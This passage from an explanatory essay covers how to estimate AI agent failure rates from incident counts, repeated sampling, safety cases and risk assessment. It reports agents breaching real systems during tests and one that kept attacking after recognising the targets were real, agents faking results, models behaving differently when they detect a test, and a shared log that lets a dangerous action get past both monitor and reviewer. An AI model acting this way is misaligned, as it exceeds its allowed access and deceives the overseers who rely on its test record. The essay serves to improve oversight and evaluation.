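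Some incident counts come without a denominator, the number of runs, so they cannot be converted into a failure rate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The rate would be 4.4% if these incidents came from 1,000 comparable runs, and 0.00044% if they came from ten million. The tally also combines several kinds of failure, each of which would need its own denominator.

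The count of reported failures can rise even if failures aren't becoming more frequent, because disclosures prompt people to search old logs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes two testing organisations reporting further cases on the same day in August. To tell whether failures became more frequent, we would need to know how many logs these organisations and others had searched before and after the count rose.

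An assessor can still use the incidents to add failure modes to a risk model and to refute a strong claim even when the number of runs is only roughly known. Suppose a developer claims that its agents escape once in a million runs. If one then escapes in a set of at most 1,000 runs, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of an escape would be at most 0.1% if the claim were true.

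To learn more from such cases, METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR also wants these researchers to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. Investigators could then recreate the situation many times and count how often the agent fails, which could provide the missing denominator for a failure rate.

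### Short-lived models and persistent users

Developers replace models so quickly that a model's safety record can be out of date before it is long enough to be useful. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities improved. In effect, it applied the old models' record to the new ones. A more capable model can also be more dangerous, because an agent that is better at hacking can do more damage when it breaks the rules.

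The operational profile is hard to define as well. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that frontier models' capabilities depend on prompts, tools and surrounding systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. Some developers describe a model's intended uses and limitations in a *system card*, but Ziosi and colleagues report that use of such documents is uneven and that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. Without such a list, nobody can tell which dangerous demands the tests left out.

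Hostile users make the profile even harder to define, because they search for requests that work and try again after a refusal. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) imitates this persistence by giving a model the same prompts many times. The method is based on electronics testing, where engineers use heat or vibration to make failures appear sooner. Broadwater instead raises the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words.

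For comparison, the study imitates an ordinary benchmark, with about 90 prompts and three answers to each at temperature zero. At that setting a model nearly always gives the same answer, so three answers provide little more information than one. Even if the three answers were independent, a model that fails a prompt 5% of the time would pass all three tries 86% of the time. A user who tried that prompt 50 times would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure.

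Broadwater found that models with similar benchmark scores can have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. Gibberish also counts as a failure, so these rates don't measure harm alone. Broadwater also warned that the intervals may be too narrow if repeated answers are correlated.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's three incidents, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, so it had reason to think that the real systems were part of the exercise. The three models responded differently to signs that the systems were real, according to Help Net Security. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, but then went back to treating the situation as a simulation. The newest, a research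 prototype, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

With only one case per model, the apparent progress could be luck. If each of the three models had a 50% chance of stopping, the probability that only the newest would stop is one in eight.

Suppose a model takes a share s of test cases for tests. Then

Failure rate in testing = s × (rate when it assumes a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it assumes reality)

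The next table uses invented rates, with s at 0.9, and assumes that the model takes every case in actual use to be real.

| Model's behaviour | Rate when it assumes a test | Rate when it assumes reality | Rate in testing | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More careful in tests | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Less careful in tests | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Testing underestimates the first model's failure rate by a factor of ten and overestimates the second's by a factor of 90. More runs of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. AISI can't yet tell how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, so its 8.2% could be too high or too low for agents that know their targets are real.

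Testers could compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Training can make this worse. MIRI's reliability engineer points out that training a model to pass tests for deception can also make it better at deceiving, which hides failures that would otherwise be evident. A clean result on a test that resembles the training is therefore weak evidence.

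### Two safeguards that share a log

Several safeguards can depend on a single one. Irregular, the private firm that provided Anthropic's test environment, also tested OpenAI's models, and Help Net Security reports that a misconfiguration gave those models internet access too. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* argues that the prompt was the only primary boundary in AISI's tests, because the environment didn't enforce the limits and no separate model approved actions as they happened.

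An invented example shows how such dependence can mask a change. A developer relies on an automatic monitor and a human reviewer to stop an agent's dangerous actions, and both work from the same log. If the log leaves out an action, neither can stop it. This happens with probability 0.01. When the log is complete, the monitor misses an action with probability 0.05 and the reviewer with probability 0.04, independently of each other:

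Probability that a dangerous action gets through ≈ 0.01 + (0.05 × 0.04) = 0.012

An analyst who overlooked the shared log might measure the two safeguards separately. With the log's failures included, the monitor would miss about 6% of actions and the reviewer about 5%. Multiplying these rates gives a probability of 0.003 that both miss an action, a quarter of the true value.

Suppose an update doubles the monitor's probability of missing an action, from 0.05 to 0.1. The probability that an action gets through rises only from 0.012 to 0.014. The table compares two ways of using 200 staged dangerous actions to look for the change.

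| What the tester counts | Expected before the update | Expected after | Alarm level | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that get past the whole system | 2.4 | 2.8 | 6 | 3.5% | 6% |
| Actions in a complete log that the monitor misses | 10 | 20 | 16 | 4.4% | 86% |

Testing the whole system would almost always miss the deterioration, but testing the monitor separately would usually reveal it. The developer still needs the total probability that an action gets through to decide what to improve first. Before the update, a perfect monitor would have reduced that probability by 0.002, while halving the log's failures would have reduced it by 0.005.

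### How far to trust a number

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers use a version of the nuclear industry's risk analysis. Assessors trace each path from a model's abilities to a possible harm and break it into steps, such as whether the ability exists, whether someone misuses it and whether harm follows. They assign each harm one of six severity levels and one of nine broad probability bands, which range from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in 10^12. They also record their evidence and assumptions. If a red team, a group that deliberately attacks the model, got past a filter 30% of the time, that figure would be partial evidence for one step.

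Broad bands avoid false precision, but uncertainty grows quickly when assessors multiply the probabilities of several steps. If three steps each have a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand.

The method also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios as its headline result, so that lower levels don't dilute it. This is another form of masking, because every scenario below the highest can get worse without changing the headline. Ten scenarios with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each also produce the same headline as one, although harm is almost ten times as likely if they are independent. The full matrix of scenarios, which the method also produces, is therefore more useful than the headline for detecting changes.

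MIRI's engineer wants companies to publish their *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safeguards. He knows of no major AI company that has done so. In the mature industries he describes, operators don't start an operation unless they can guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence. By that standard, the lack of a credible estimate is itself a reason not to proceed.

An estimate is also hard to act on without an agreed limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' written safety policies. One company scored 0% on stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers and 10% on stating it partly in numbers. It received the 10% only because it had mentioned an intention to quantify risks.

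A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied an *inability argument*, which claims that a model cannot cause a certain harm, here through cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in a fragment with seven parts, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole fragment would be only 70%. To reach 95% overall, a case with 100 parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

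These figures assume that the parts are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Two arguments for the same claim that each justify 80% confidence would together justify 96% if they were independent, but not if both relied on the same benchmark. Barrett and colleagues also propose using language models instead of experts to estimate the probabilities, so that others can repeat the process. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, especially if the language models have the same blind spots.

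The confidence calculation follows Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which distinguishes numerical claims from absolute ones, such as "this system has no faults". An assessor can use confidence in an absolute claim as the starting point for conservative Bayesian inference. That works for a simple protection program, but nobody can credibly claim that a frontier model has no faults.

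Inability arguments are also becoming harder to support with existing tests. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate is based on few long tasks, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current task set. If a model completed four out of five such tasks, the exact interval for its success rate would be 28% to 99.5%, so a tester couldn't tell whether the true rate was above 50%. An inability argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do, but "at least 16 hours" is a lower limit.

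There are also reasons not to give such numbers too much weight. Ziosi and colleagues report a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, which they attribute to rapid technological change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, so each figure reflects one person's judgement.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies a different problem, which is that analysts can't assign probabilities to events they haven't thought of. Suppose the listed scenarios add up to a risk of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that the list omits one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The possible omission adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimated risk, ten times the listed total. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed scenarios while another independently estimates their likelihood and damage.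 This should lengthen the list, but nobody can know when it is complete.

Supporters of numerical estimates accept some of these limits. Wisakanto and colleagues reject exact probabilities for unprecedented events and acknowledge that other assessors may not reproduce their results. Barrett and colleagues find numerical confidence hard to justify, but think searching for doubts improves the safety case. Numbers are most useful where someone has counted failures and demands, as in AISI's tests. An estimate of the total risk of catastrophe depends mainly on judgement, so readers learn more from its assumptions than from the final figure.

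### What to demand from a published estimate

Anyone who publishes a failure estimate for an AI model should provide:

- The number of failures and demands, what counted as each, and which failures shared a run or a cause.
- An interval and the method behind it. A Bayesian estimate should come with results for at least two priors.
- The exact model version, instructions, tools and safeguards in the tests, with every known difference from the released product.
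- The source of the operational profile, and the changes to the model or its use that would make the estimate out of date.
- Any signs that the model recognised the tests, and whether the developer had trained it on similar ones.
- Separate results for each safeguard and for anything that several safeguards rely on.
- The error rates of any automatic failure detector, including what people found when they reviewed outputs that it had not flagged.
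- The results of similar evaluations, including those without failures.
- A clear distinction between counts and judgements, with the names of the people who made the judgements and any stake they have in the result.
- The highest acceptable failure probability, chosen before testing, and what the developer will do if the interval includes higher values.
- Enough access for independent researchers to repeat the tests.
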